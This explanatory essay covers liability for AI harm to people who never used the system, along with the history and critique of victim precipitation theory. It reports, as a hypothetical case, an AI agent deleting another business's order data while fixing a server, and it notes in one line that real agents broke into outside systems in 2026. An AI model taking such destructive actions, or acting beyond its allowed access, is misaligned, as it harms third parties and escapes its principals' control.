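# Assigning responsibility when AI systems harm people who never used them

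## Who is harmed by an AI system they never used, and who could answer for it?

Liability for AI harm concerns who must answer and pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone. Some of the injured are users, who typed a question and followed the answer. Others are non-users, whom lawyers also call third parties or bystanders. These are people or organisations harmed by an AI system they did not use. Dividing responsibility for that harm is mainly a matter for tort law, the branch of civil law under which injured people claim money from whoever injured them. It also draws on the psychology of blame and on criminology, where scholars once debated whether victims share responsibility for crimes against them.

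In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave mock jurors an invented case. A fan of a TikTok influencer used voice-cloning tools on her public videos to make fake recordings of her crying that she had been kidnapped. He made one with a general-purpose AI system and the rest with older, non-AI software, and shared them all on a fan forum. An anonymous scammer downloaded them, rang the influencer's husband and played him one. The husband panicked and sent $100,000 without first calling his wife, whose phone was on all day. Police found neither the scammer nor the money, so the couple sued the fan and the company behind the AI system.

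Real cases are similar but involve smaller sums. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a call that Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in Martinez, California, received one morning in May. A man told her that a drug cartel had her daughter, then played what sounded like the daughter sobbing. Her daughter was at work the whole time, but Del Mastro followed the man's orders for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico.

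Four parties recur in these disputes. The developer trains or fine-tunes the AI model. The deployer puts a system into service for others, or uses it to run an operation. The user gives the system instructions, and the non-user is the person harmed. In the invented case, one company is both developer and deployer, the fan is the user, and the couple are the non-users. Developer and deployer are often different firms, as when Microsoft built its Bing chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4. Nguyen and colleagues mostly leave the division of responsibility between the two to contract law, since companies of that size can bargain over the risk.

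The scammer fits none of the four roles. He downloaded a file but never used the AI system himself. The user and the wrongdoer can therefore be different people, and the wrongdoer may be the only one who can't be found.

### How the harm reaches a non-user

A user can aim the system at somebody, as scammers do when they clone a daughter's voice to frighten her mother. A deployer can rely on a bad output: an example in Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) has a British hospital trust buy a diagnostic tool from an outside developer and harm a patient because the tool is defective. Or an AI agent can do damage that nobody asked for. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, describes agents as systems that plan and carry out complex tasks with only limited human involvement. In another of the mock-jury cases, a restaurant owner gives such an agent a server password and tells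 it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the disk full and deletes old order data, most of which belongs to the electronics shop that shares the server. The shop loses $100,000. (In 2026 agents from OpenAI and Anthropic went further and broke into outside organisations' systems.)

These routes differ mostly in what the people involved intended. The fake kidnapping is hard to assign to just one of them because the fan meant to make the recordings but did not mean for anyone to extort money with them.

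### Cause, fault, blame, duty and payment

Everyday speech runs these five notions together under the word "responsible". Most of the disagreements about non-users turn on keeping them apart.

Causing a harm is the weakest kind of responsibility for it. Lawyers usually test for causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the conduct. Nguyen and colleagues trained their participants with the example of a pensioner who loses $100,000 in Social Security benefits to an identity thief. If he had died before retirement, there would have been no benefits to steal, so by the but-for test his staying alive is a cause of the loss, though it is obviously not a fault.

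For fault, the participants also had to find a lack of reasonable care and a harm that a reasonable observer could foresee from that kind of conduct. If the same pensioner had once forged his parents' will to cheat his sister, that would be wrongful but unrelated to the theft, so it would not count as fault in this case either. The researchers did count it as fault if he had posted his Social Security number online and the thief had used it, because that meets every condition. The thief is also at fault, since several people can be at fault for the same loss.

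People can blame things that the law does not recognise as capable of fault. Over a third of the mock jurors assigned some fault to the AI system itself. Nguyen and colleagues use "blame" and "fault" interchangeably for the percentages their jurors gave, but in a real courtroom the two can differ, and a claimant needs a finding of fault.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to injure certain other people, and it exists before anything goes wrong. Someone may be able to prevent a harm without having a duty to prevent it. In the deleted-data case, the AI company could easily have built a feature that asks before deleting files, but the researchers wrote the case so that the company had no obligation to check whose files were on the server.

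Finally, the person who has to pay may not have been careless. Vicarious liability, for example, makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong. The person most at fault may also avoid paying, as when a scammer disappears.

### What a claimant has to prove

Where no contract covers the loss, the usual claim is for negligence. Lawyers count its elements in slightly different ways, but they come to this:

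1. Duty: the defendant owed the claimant reasonable care.
2. Breach: the defendant took less care than a reasonable person would have taken.
3. Causation: the breach brought about the harm, and the link between them is close enough for a court to accept, which is largely a matter of whether the harm was foreseeable.
4. Damage: the claimant suffered a loss that the law recognises.

A claimant who fails on any one of them gets nothing. The couple have a decent case against the fan. The scam would have failed without his recordings, he could have kept them to himself, and he had accepted forum rules that banned fake recordings of real people. They would still have to persuade a court that a hobbyist on a forum owes a duty to the families of the people he imitates. Their claim against the AI company fails on causation, because the police could not tell which recording the scammer had played.

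Under strict liability, the claimant must show a defect, a loss and a causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) traces the idea to the mid-twentieth century, when American courts eased the burden of proof for people who had no realistic way to show what had gone wrong inside a factory.

An American car case shows how much difference this can make to a bystander. In 1967 a four-month-old Chrysler drifted across a double line near Albany, New York, and hit the Codlings' car head on. The jury found that Chrysler had not been negligent but that the car was unfit for its purpose. It awarded the Codlings $350,000, of which Chrysler owed $250,000 after a settlement with the other driver. New York's highest court upheld the awards in *Codling v Paglia* (Jones, 1973). The Codlings did not have to identify the specific fault in the steering, because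 the jury could infer a defect from the way the car had behaved. That would be a great help to anyone injured by an AI system whose workings nobody can fully explain.

Such a person may well be unable to use the rule, though. *Law Proofing the Future* presents strict liability as an option for AI systems that physically injure their users or bystanders, but a family tricked out of its savings has no physical injury. Whittaker writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that Britain's strict-liability statute currently covers AI only inside tangible products such as robots, so it would probably not cover a voice-cloning website, which is only software.

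### What sets non-users apart

Companies in the AI supply chain and their customers can agree in advance who bears which risk, but a non-user has no contract with them. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says the issues become harder where no contract exists. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that an outsider whom the companies' contract does not address must look to the general law for a remedy, if there is one. It also notes that English law has not settled how a contract that divides risk in advance affects negligence claims in a case with several AI agents.

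Consent is also missing, or the wrong person gives it. Arshad reports a 2025 assessment of six voice-cloning products by Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. Four of them let testers copy a voice from public audio after ticking a box to confirm that they had the legal right to do so. The user ticks the box, and nobody asks the owner of the voice, who may not know that a clone exists until a relative gets a call that uses it.

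A driver accepts some risk from cars and gets to drive one, but a bystander bears risk without getting anything in return. Jones argued that the cost of injuries should fall on the system of mass production, where manufacturers would pass part of it on to buyers, who at least get a safer product for the money.

Courts once gave bystanders less protection because the manufacturer had promised them nothing. Peters (1969), writing for the Supreme Court of California in *Elmore v. American Motors Corp*, argued that if the law distinguishes between buyers and bystanders at all, it should favour bystanders. Buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker, while the driver coming the other way can do neither. This reasoning applies quite well to AI, because the influencer did not choose the cloning tool, could not test it and had no setting to switch off.

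Some non-users are less helpless. The hospital patient hopes to gain from the diagnosis and has a relationship with the hospital, if not with the developer. The electronics-shop owner had set up the shared server himself and ignored two emails recommending backups. The term "non-user" describes a person's relation to the AI system, but how much that person could have done about the harm varies from case to case.

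### Why responsibility is hard to trace

A non-user who decides to sue must work out whom to sue. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, says it is uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with general-purpose AI. This is partly because responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users, sometimes in different countries. Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* adds that no single actor sees the whole chain, since the provider may not know how a customer will use the system. Non-users, who are outside the chain, see even less of it.

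The systems are also opaque. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often cannot trace how an input led to an output, and that developers keep much of what they know about their own risk management private. A claimant may therefore know exactly what happened but be unable to connect it to any decision a company made. AI agents make that connection harder to establish, because fewer human decisions lie between the instruction and the damage.

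A claimant cannot sue the AI system itself, even though it is the most immediate cause of the harm. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that current law treats an AI system as an object that can cause harm, so claims have to go to its owner, manufacturer or user. If a human technician had carelessly wiped the shop's files, the shop could have claimed against the technician's employer without showing that the employer did anything wrong. Whittaker reports that English law offers no such route for an AI system, because vicarious liability requires a legal person who committed the wrong. The shop must therefore show that some human or company was careless.

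English lawyers are more confident than Bengio and colleagues that courts can handle this. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is a legal statement on unintended AI harms that Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for technology. According to Whittaker, who advised on the statement, its conclusion is that existing law is flexible enough. Where the but-for test fails, for example, judges can sometimes ask whether a defendant materially contributed to the damage. But Whittaker also concedes that opaque and highly autonomous systems pose the hardest problems, and that very few AI cases have reached the courts. The two views may be less opposed than they look, because the lawyers are mostly discussing legal principles while Bengio and colleagues are mostly discussing evidence.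 Claimants who cannot obtain the evidence get little help from a legal principle that would support their claim.

### The non-user's own conduct

When the scammer is gone, the system cannot be sued and the company's part is impossible to prove, people tend to turn their attention to whoever is left. In this case, the influencer posted the videos and her husband did not call her. Both facts are but-for causes of the loss, and the mock jurors knew about both.

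Even Jones's judgment, which did so much for bystanders, made the manufacturer liable only if the injured person could not have averted the injury by reasonable care. Frank Codling met that condition because he had slowed almost to a stop before the Chrysler hit him, and there was little else he could have done. The husband could have hung up and called his wife. But he was frightened and had just heard her voice, and it is not obvious that a reasonable person in his position would have stopped to check.

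When, if ever, should a harmed non-user's own conduct count against them? Under the harshest American rule, the couple would lose the entire $100,000 if they were found 1% at fault. The question is older than AI. Criminologists gave one answer with victim precipitation, the theory that a victim's own conduct sets off some crimes, and most of their successors came to regret it.

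## What did victim precipitation theory claim?

Victim precipitation theory began as a complaint that criminologists studied only criminals. Its founders argued that many crimes are interactions between two people, so explaining them requires studying both. Some founders also claimed that the victim shares the guilt, but that does not follow from the need to study both people.

### Born victims

Hans von Hentig (1940) put the argument to American readers in *Remarks on the Interaction of Perpetrator and Victim*, after emigrating from Germany. He accepted that many victims contribute nothing to the crime. He also set aside real links that don't help prevent crime, such as robbers going after people with money. He was interested in cases where the behaviour of the two parties interlocks and the victim seems to lead the offender into temptation. He reasoned that if there are born criminals,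 there must also be born victims. The premise that criminals are born now looks doubtful. Von Mayenburg explains in *Geborene Opfer* that eugenic and biological ideas had entered German criminology before 1945, and that criminologists pictured social life as a struggle for existence.

Von Hentig sorted typical murder victims into four types. The depressive victim no longer looks after himself. For example, a Belgian lawyer wrote to a friend that he longed to withdraw from the world, and soon afterwards walked into an ambush in an empty house in Brussels. The greedy victim ignores warning signs for profit, like the black-market sugar trader who went alone at night into a wood near Dresden carrying several thousand marks. The "wanton" victim takes sexual risks. The tormentor bullies his family for years until one of them kills him.

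Only the tormentor has clearly wronged his killer. The lawyer was unhappy, and the main example of a wanton victim, 17-year-old Irene Munro, had gone to a quiet stretch of beach with two men she had just met. Von Hentig's evidence about her was some acquaintances' testimony about her male admirers and a medical expert's finding that she was menstruating. He also held some daughters partly responsible in cases of incest. These individual cases cannot show how often victims behave in these ways.

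His argument was stronger for fraud, because a confidence trick cannot work unless the target does something, usually handing over money. Von Hentig cited swindlers and a crime-detection expert who agreed that the ideal target hopes for a dishonest profit. Swindlers are poor witnesses on this, since it suits them to think that their victims deserved it. The cloned-voice kidnappings do not fit this description. Deborah Del Mastro paid out of fear for her daughter and stood to gain nothing. Von Hentig noted that swindlers also exploit pity, using a coughing old man or a fainting woman, for example, and that an emotional assault overcomes caution. But he did not ask whether someone deceived in that way has contributed anything beyond ordinary human feeling.

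His 1948 book, *The Criminal and His Victim*, expanded the list to thirteen types. *The Victim and His Criminal* (Schafer, 1967) lists them as the young, the female, the old, the mentally ill or disabled, immigrants, minorities, the "dull", the depressed, the acquisitive, the wanton, the lonesome and heartbroken, the tormentor, and a mixed last group that includes people facing blackmail. Most of these labels describe a weakness rather than anything the person did. An immigrant who is still learning the language may be easier to cheat, but that does not make the cheating partly her doing. Time magazine nonetheless told its readers that many victims of crime "practically ask for it".

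### A scale of guilt

Beniamin Mendelsohn came to the subject as a criminal defence lawyer. According to Sengstock (1976), in *The Culpable Victim in Mendelsohn's Typology*, he began his studies in the late 1930s to help other defence lawyers prepare their cases. A lawyer in that position looks for anything about the victim that might reduce the client's guilt. Mendelsohn's scale, which he published in 1956, does the same for victims in general, grading them by their guilt relative to the offender's:

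1. The completely innocent victim, such as a child or somebody attacked while unconscious.
2. The victim with minor guilt, often someone who acted out of ignorance.
3. The voluntary victim, who is as guilty as the offender, as in a suicide pact.
4. The victim who is guiltier than the offender, having provoked or induced the crime.
5. The victim who alone is guilty, such as an attacker whose target kills him in self-defence.
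6. The imaginary victim, who has suffered nothing and accuses somebody falsely.

Mendelsohn did not say how many victims belong in each category, but Sengstock thinks that because his examples of innocent victims are children and unconscious people, readers will assume that a conscious adult must be partly to blame. The scale also has no method for measuring guilt, so two people could put the same victim two steps apart and have no way to settle the disagreement. Schafer, who was sympathetic to the project, thought that both Mendelsohn and von Hentig had based their categories on speculation.

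Mendelsohn probably gave the field its name as well. In *Theories of Victimisation*, Norgaard and Roebuck trace the word "victimology" to a lecture he gave to Romanian psychiatrists in 1947. In *The Vital Role of Victimology in the Rehabilitation of Offenders*, Fattah credits the American psychiatrist Fredric Wertham, who used it in 1949. Wertham wanted a science of victims because he thought the authorities were complacent about protecting them, a very different concern from how guilty victims were.

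### Who struck first?

For a study published in 1957, the American criminologist Marvin Wolfgang counted cases rather than relying on anecdotes, using police files on 588 consecutive criminal homicides in Philadelphia from 1948 to 1952. He classed a homicide as victim-precipitated if the victim had been the first to use physical force against the eventual killer. In practice, the victim had either used a deadly weapon first or landed the first blow in a quarrel. Dietz reports in *Victim-Precipitated Criminal Homicide* that 150 cases, or 26%, met this definition.

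Wolfgang then compared those 150 cases with the other 438. The precipitated killings more often involved a male victim, a Black victim, a female killer, a married couple or a stabbing. Alcohol was present in 74% of them and in 60% of the rest. Victims in the precipitated cases were more likely than other homicide victims to have a police record, including for violence, and the killers were less likely than other killers to have one.

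From this, Wolfgang concluded that many victims resemble offenders, and that chance probably often decides which of two potential offenders is killed. That is a reasonable reading of a drunken fight between two men with criminal records, but it fits less well where a wife killed a husband who had hit her first. Judging by the figures, his sample probably included a fair number of such cases. In a later paper, he proposed that the typical victim of this kind wants to destroy himself out of unconscious guilt and provokes a friend or spouse into doing it for him, though nothing in a police file could establish such a motive.

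Even the basic count is uncertain, because the person who could best dispute the killer's account is dead. Sengstock notes that in mutual fights the files often left it unclear who had started. Missing information can also push the figure down. Dietz describes a Chicago follow-up in which Voss and Hepburn, using nearly the same definition, found 118 precipitated cases among 311 homicides with adequate records, or 38%. Curtis looked at 668 solved homicides in 17 American cities and got 22%, which rose to 39% when he left out the cases with too little information. Wolfgang's 26% could therefore be too low or too high.

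Sengstock places these killings in Mendelsohn's fifth category, where only the victim is guilty. That seems wrong, because Wolfgang counted criminal homicides, and a killing that the law fully accepts as self-defence is not a crime. His label describes how the violence started, and the killer is still guilty of an offence.

### From a first blow to a bad reputation

Menachem Amir, an Israeli criminologist, applied the idea to rape in an article of 1967 and a book of 1971. He too worked from Philadelphia police files. Cortina, Rabelo and Holland (2017), in *Beyond Blaming the Victim*, quote his definition, under which a woman precipitated her own rape in any of these situations:

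- She agreed to sex, "or so it was deemed", and changed her mind before it happened.
- She "did not react strongly enough" when the man suggested it.
- She was in a risky situation "marred with sexuality", especially if someone could interpret her language or gestures as indecent.

In the early 1970s Time reported Amir's view that women precipitate fewer than 20% of rapes by being "negligent or reckless or seductive". This view was fairly moderate in the field, since the magazine also found victimologists who argued that rape victims invite attack. Curtis, who studied several violent crimes, judged provocation fairly common in homicide and serious assault but perhaps least relevant in rape.

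Wolfgang and Amir used the same term and the same city's police files, but they counted different things, so their percentages are less comparable than they look. Wolfgang required an act by the victim, usually a wrongful one, since people are not generally entitled to start a fight. Amir included things a woman has every right to do, such as saying no after saying yes, as well as things she failed to do.

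The two definitions also call for different evidence. Wolfgang's depends on who threw the first punch, which a witness could in principle have seen. Amir's includes the phrase "or so it was deemed", which allows somebody's opinion of what the woman wanted to count, and the rapist has the strongest motive for holding that opinion. Wolfgang looked only at the violent encounter. Amir, as Cortina and colleagues point out, also counted victims' "bad reputations" from before the attack, which may have had nothing to do with the man who attacked them.

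An invented case shows the gap between Wolfgang's definition and Amir's. Suppose a man known for brawling is drinking in a rough bar. He swears at a stranger and agrees to fight him outside, then changes his mind and mumbles that he is going home. The stranger follows him out and kills him. Under Wolfgang's definition, the victim did not precipitate the homicide, because he would have had to use force first and he used none. If Amir's wording covered fights, he would meet it in several ways. He agreed and then withdrew, he did not object strongly enough, he was in a risky place, his language was offensive and his reputation was bad.

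The couple in the fake-kidnapping case did nothing that resembles a first blow. Someone applying a test like Amir's would still find reasons to blame them, because the influencer put her voice on TikTok, where anyone could copy it, and her husband failed to make a phone call. It is hard to think of a victim who couldn't be blamed this way.

### Explanation, prevention and blame

The theory had strengths, and Fattah makes the best case for it. Theories about an offender's personality cannot explain why he attacked this person on this evening, or why most men who are violent at home are rarely violent elsewhere. In Fattah's account, killers seldom act for gain. Most are overreacting to an insult, a betrayal or a blow, so an explanation has to include what happened between the two people beforehand. He also collects evidence that victims and offenders are often the same people at different times.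 In Canada, for example, 45% of homicide victims in 1991 had a criminal record. This supports Wolfgang's point about chance, at least for violence among people already familiar with it.

The practical argument for the theory was that it could help prevent crime. If a potential victim's behaviour affects the outcome, people can learn to behave more safely without waiting for somebody to reform the criminals. Time mentioned a 1969 study of bus drivers which found that three drivers killed in robberies had vowed not to let any "punk kid" rob them, and had tried to use guns that company rules did not allow. A bus company that knows this can give its drivers useful advice without believing that the three men deserved to die. At the end of his article, Von Hentig also suggested that keeping the two parties apart at the dangerous moment could prevent the crime.

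Several of these writers insisted that they were explaining crimes, not excusing them. Von Hentig wrote that his concern was the factual relationship between the two parties, and that the law's classifications were a separate matter. Fattah lists blaming the victim among the techniques that offenders use to quiet their consciences. The claim to be only explaining crimes mostly holds for Wolfgang's study, because who struck first is a question of fact and his definition doesn't mention guilt. It fails for Mendelsohn, whose scale measures only guilt. Amir wrote that his approach "does not make any offender innocent", but in the same sentence he mildly blamed the victim by calling some of the men "less guilty" and the victim "perhaps also responsible".

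Schafer abandoned the distinction more openly. In a 1967 paper for a US presidential commission on crime, he suggested that the new interest in victims might signal the decline of the idea that the offender alone is responsible. He wanted criminal justice to consider the "functional responsibility" of both parties, meaning the part each plays in a social relationship, and to put less weight on the offender's isolated act. He did not spell out in the paper what this would require of a victim, but in his book the following year he gave people a duty not to provoke crimes against themselves. Earlier victimologists had mostly described what victims did, whereas Schafer's duty meant that a victim who provoked a crime had done something wrong.

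The duty was also very broad. In the passages that Sengstock quotes, a victim's contribution can range from provocation to passivity, or to making somebody aware of an opportunity. Schafer wrote that "in a way, the victim is always the cause of a crime". This is trivially true of but-for causes, because a thief needs somebody to steal from. Sengstock mocks Schafer's reasoning, under which retirees would be responsible for the theft of their own social-security cheques.

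Schafer's own data gave little support to such a duty. He studied 721 inmates of Florida prisons who had committed homicide, serious assault or violent theft. Sengstock reports that Schafer found direct provocation by the victim in 6% of cases and victim passivity in another 4%. The idea still reached the public. Sengstock recalls a public-service announcement that told drivers to lock their cars so as not to lead some poor boy into crime.

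## Why was victim precipitation rejected, and what survived?

Amir's rape study did more than any critic to discredit victim precipitation. Hunt (2014), in *The Influence of Audience Presence on Cases of Victim Precipitated Homicide*, still uses the concept to study killings, but concedes that Amir's work looked so much like victim blaming that it nearly halted research on the subject. The objections that followed apply more strongly to Amir's work than to Wolfgang's, and a few don't apply to Wolfgang's at all.

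### A sample made only of crimes

Wolfgang and Amir both worked from police files on crimes that had happened. Those files leave out people who behaved the same way as the victims and came to no harm, so on their own they can't show whether the behavior raised the risk. Suppose 30% of a city's robbery victims had been flashing cash in a bar beforehand. If 30% of all the customers in those bars do the same, robbers are not picking them out, and the habit doesn't explain the robberies.

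Franklin and Franklin made this point in 1976 with an example, quoted by Cortina and colleagues, of a woman walking alone at night on an unlit street. If nobody attacked her, nobody would say that she had precipitated a crime. The label depends on what the attacker later did, so it cannot explain why he did it. The same problem arises if we say that the influencer's TikTok videos precipitated the extortion. Huge numbers of people put their voices online, and her videos look like a contribution to extortion only because extortion followed.

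Wolfgang's definition is less circular, because a researcher can establish who struck first without knowing how the fight ended. A researcher could therefore compare fights that end in a death with fights that don't. Wolfgang did not make that comparison, so his 26% figure shows how often the person who died had struck first, but not how much more dangerous striking first makes a quarrel.

Weis and Borges objected in 1973 that under Amir's wording, a rapist's imagination was enough to make a woman a precipitating victim. According to *Introduction to Victimology* (2018), a textbook chapter, Amir himself concluded that the offender's interpretation mattered more than what the victim actually did. That may well be true, but it is a finding about rapists that Amir had recorded as a finding about women. Cortina and colleagues report that FBI researchers later found little use for victim precipitation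 and, sensibly, studied offenders' thinking and misperceptions instead.

Berger and Searles (1985) listed what the theory has to assume about rape: that the offender is passive until the victim prompts him to act, that her behaviour is both necessary and sufficient for the crime, and that her intentions can be inferred from what happened to her. None of this is believable. Amir himself had classed most of the Philadelphia rapes as planned. Most men who meet a drunk woman do not attack her, and men also attack sober women. The assumption about intentions did harm outside criminology too. In 1978 the psychoanalyst Irwin Kutash wrote that a victim "may compulsively and repetitively invite attack" out of unconscious guilt, and recommended therapy to stop the invitations.

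A defender of Wolfgang can reject all three assumptions and keep the count of who struck first, but must give up Wolfgang's speculation that the victim had wanted to die.

### Curtis's recount

The figures for rape proved unreliable too. Lynn Curtis co-wrote *Crimes of Violence*, a 1969 report to a US presidential commission that contains the 17-city survey behind Curtis's homicide figure. The survey covered 3,789 encounters between victims and offenders in 1967, including assaults, robberies and rapes. Curtis later presented the findings to an academic audience in *Victim Precipitation and Violent Crime* (1974).

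| Crime | What counted as precipitation | Precipitated | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homicide | Victim used force first | 22.0% | 44.2% |
| Serious assault | Victim used force first, or insinuating words or gestures | 14.4% | 51.0% |
| Armed robbery | Victim took too little care of money or valuables | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Unarmed robbery | Same as for armed robbery | 6.1% | 10.1% |
| Rape | Victim agreed to sex and then withdrew, or clearly invited it | 4.4% | 12.6% |

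Amir had classified almost one in five rapes as victim-precipitated. Curtis's survey found 4.4%, using a definition that still counted a woman's change of mind as precipitation. Counting every unclear case as precipitated would raise the total to only 17%. Hunt reports that Curtis attributed the difference to Amir's inclusion of women's "bad" reputations, and thought leaving reputation out gave a more reliable result. That probably explains part of the gap, though the two studies also covered different cities and years.

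Later studies have not settled what share of homicides are victim-precipitated. Hunt cites figures of 36% for San Francisco, nearly 50% for the Australian state of Victoria and 13.4% for Buffalo, New York. In *Victim Precipitation* (2013), Muftic and Hunt found that 48.9% of the 895 Dallas homicides they studied met their definition.

Much of this spread seems to come from differing definitions. The Buffalo researcher, Sobol, kept a separate category for people who died because of their own involvement in crimes such as burglary, drug dealing or prostitution. They made up another 31.8% of his victims. Including them raises Buffalo's figure from 13.4% to 45.2%, close to those for Dallas and Victoria. The Victorian study counted people killed while committing crimes, and Hunt's thesis on the Dallas killings also used Sobol's extra category. That category can include people who did dangerous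 work but were not violent themselves, such as a drug dealer shot by a robber.

So the homicide finding survived in a modest form, which is that in a fair number of killings, the person who died used force first. This finding can also help people whom nobody would accuse of victim blaming. In all five of the typical homicides in *Crimes of Violence*, a man was attacking a woman when she killed him or he died in the struggle. One husband had attacked his wife with a milk bottle, a brick and a piece of concrete block before she stabbed him, and her best defence is that he started it. Muftic (2007), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Victim Precipitation Among Men and Women Arrested*, likewise tried to separate precipitation from blame to understand violence between partners.

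Robbery victims, by contrast, had not provoked anyone. The survey's test for them was whether they had taken reasonable care of themselves, and one example of failing it was walking home through a park at night when there was a longer but safer road. The same word therefore covered both violence, such as a man beating his wife with concrete, and carelessness, such as taking a short cut.

### Blaming the Victim

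The American psychologist William Ryan popularised the phrase "blaming the victim" with his 1971 book of that name, which was mainly about poverty and racism. He argued that well-meaning experts would pick a social problem, study the people who suffered from it, find how they differed from everyone else and treat the difference as the cause. The experts could then design a programme to correct those people. If poor Black children did badly at school, for example, the experts examined their families rather than the school.

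Von Hentig's list of victim types fits this description rather well. *Ideology of Victim Precipitation* (Timmer and Norman, 1984) made a similar criticism of crime policy. It argued that if individuals are thought to generate crime, then only individuals can prevent it, so the authorities tell people to be careful and leave the social causes alone. The political scientist Robert Elias added that the theory drew attention away from failures of law enforcement.

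A finding can be politically unwelcome and still be true, so this kind of objection cannot refute it. But the objection does identify a bias in the method. A researcher who records only what two people did will find causes only in those two people. Wolfgang's and Amir's tables do not include a police force that ignored earlier calls or a landlord who left the lights broken.

Feminist critics were more concerned with what happened in court. Berger and Searles argued that precipitation turns sexist excuses into a causal theory, and that the woman's behaviour then becomes a reason to doubt that the man had criminal intent. Cortina and colleagues connect such beliefs with police work as well, citing research suggesting that myths about rape influenced decisions to leave thousands of forensic kits untested. By 2005 the International Association of Chiefs of Police was telling officers to reassure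 victims that nobody had the right to assault them, whatever they had done.

Cortina and colleagues think people single out rape victims for blame, and observe that nobody accuses a burgled family of inviting crime by owning nice things. Quillette's *A Modest Defense of Victim Blaming* (2023) disputes this, claiming that research consistently shows people do not treat rape victims as more culpable than other victims. It also claims that most people criticise anyone who took an obvious risk, while still putting most of the blame on the offender. The robbery figures in *Crimes of Violence* give this some support, because they show that criminologists applied victim precipitation to robbery too.

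Criticising burglary and rape victims equally can still affect their cases differently. No burglary jury takes an unlocked door as evidence that the owner agreed to the burglary. In a rape trial, consent is often the only issue in dispute, so a remark about the victim's drinking can lead to an acquittal.

### Why observers turn on victims

The psychologists Melvin Lerner and Carolyn Simmons tested one explanation in 1966. They showed 72 female students what looked like another student receiving painful electric shocks for mistakes in a memory task. The shocks were fake. Some observers expected to watch her suffer through a second session. Others could vote to move her to a version of the task with rewards instead of shocks, and learned that the vote had succeeded. In one condition, she reluctantly agreed to continue so the observers could get course credit.

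Afterwards, the students rated her personality. Those who expected her to get more shocks and could not stop them rated her worse than those who believed they had rescued her. The ratings were lowest when she was suffering for the observers' benefit, even though they had reason to be grateful to her. Lerner and Simmons concluded that people need to believe in a just world, where people get what they deserve. Someone who can't put an injustice right can protect that belief by thinking less of the victim.

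The students rated the victim's character, not her share of the fault, and reactions in a laboratory may not match judgments in court. Still, she had only volunteered and made ordinary mistakes. If observers think less of a victim like that, a strong feeling that another victim "must have done something" is poor evidence that they did. The effect should also be strongest where nobody can catch the offender or repair the loss.

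The Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie asked in 1986 who gets sympathy without having to fight for it. His "ideal victim" is weak, is doing something respectable and is somewhere she can't be criticised for being. The offender is big, bad and a stranger to her. Christie's example was an old woman walking home at midday after caring for her sick sister, when a large man hits her and takes her bag to buy drink or drugs. A young man hit by an acquaintance in a bar may get less sympathy even if he is hurt more seriously. Deborah Del Mastro, frightened for her daughter, comes fairly close to Christie's ideal. The owner of the electronics shop, who hadn't read two warnings about backups, does not, even though the AI agent destroyed his data without his involvement.

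### Studying risk without blame

By the late 1970s, some criminologists thought they could study victims without blaming them. Hindelang, Gottfredson and Garofalo published their lifestyle-exposure theory in 1978, and Gottfredson explained it in a paper for Dahmann and Sasfy's *Victimology Research Agenda Development* (1980). Age, sex, income and marital status affect what people can afford and what others expect of them. These constraints shape people's routines of work and leisure, which determine how often they are near likely offenders at dangerous times and places. A young single man who goes out at night runs more risk than a married pensioner at home, regardless of what either deserves.

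The theory drew on surveys that asked ordinary people whether they had been victims of crime. Those surveys included people who had not been, a comparison group that the police files lacked. They also showed that some people and households were victimized repeatedly, more often than would be expected by chance. Gottfredson admitted, however, that researchers rarely measured how people spent their time. They inferred it from age, sex and income, so they could not be sure that routines explained who was victimized.

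Cohen and Felson (1979), in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends*, asked why reported robbery in the United States rose by 263% and homicide by 188% between 1960 and 1975, although urban poverty had been falling. According to their routine activity theory, a predatory crime needs a motivated offender, a suitable target and the absence of a capable guardian at the same place and time. Americans were spending more of their day away from home, so they met more strangers and left their houses empty more often. Those houses also contained more things worth stealing. Crime could therefore rise even if no more people wanted to commit it.

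This theory explains crime partly by what victims do, without blaming them. A woman who takes a job leaves her house unguarded, but she has not been careless. The theory also identifies changes that several people can make. For example, a neighbour can keep watch, or a manufacturer can make the goods harder to steal.

Feminist critics accepted some of this. Cohen and Felson took the offender's motivation as given, but that motivation is most of what needs explaining about rape. Schwartz and Pitts (1995), in *Exploring a Feminist Routine Activities Approach to Explaining Sexual Assault*, kept the framework but included men in the explanation. They asked whether women were at greater risk if they drank more, or if they had male friends who got women drunk for sex. *Feminist Routine Activities Theory and Bystander Intervention* notes another difficulty they raised, which is that the usual guardians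 may not protect women from violence, since the man who walks a woman home may be the one who attacks her.

Titus (1995), in *Activity Theory and the Victim*, suspected that the fear of seeming to blame victims had also put researchers off studying victims' routines, though victims could benefit from the results. According to a review from the Canadian Criminal Justice Association, Fattah makes the broader complaint that advocacy and ideology have largely replaced value-free science in victimology.

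Critics have reason to doubt the claim to neutrality, because writers on risk keep returning to the victim's fault. In *Victimology Today*, Fattah compares victims' lifestyles to smoking and sunbathing, and his ten risk factors range from where people live to their "negligence and carelessness". He remarks that people could easily avoid many of the risks. *Introduction to Victimology* distinguishes victim facilitation, which makes a crime easier and carries no blame, from victim precipitation, which it defines as the victim's responsibility. Yet a photo caption on the same page says that a car owner who left his keys inside made the theft easier, "thus precipitating his victimization".

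### Back at the office

Researchers who study bullying and abuse at work have since taken up victim precipitation. Karl Aquino and Kristin Byron wrote in 2002 that some employees "consciously or unconsciously participate" in the events that make them targets. Cortina and colleagues searched Google Scholar for works that mentioned both victim precipitation and mistreatment at work. They found 65 from 2001 to 2005, 153 from 2006 to 2010 and 361 from 2011 to 2015. Between 2006 and 2015, the five leading criminology journals published only three articles that referred to the theory favourably.

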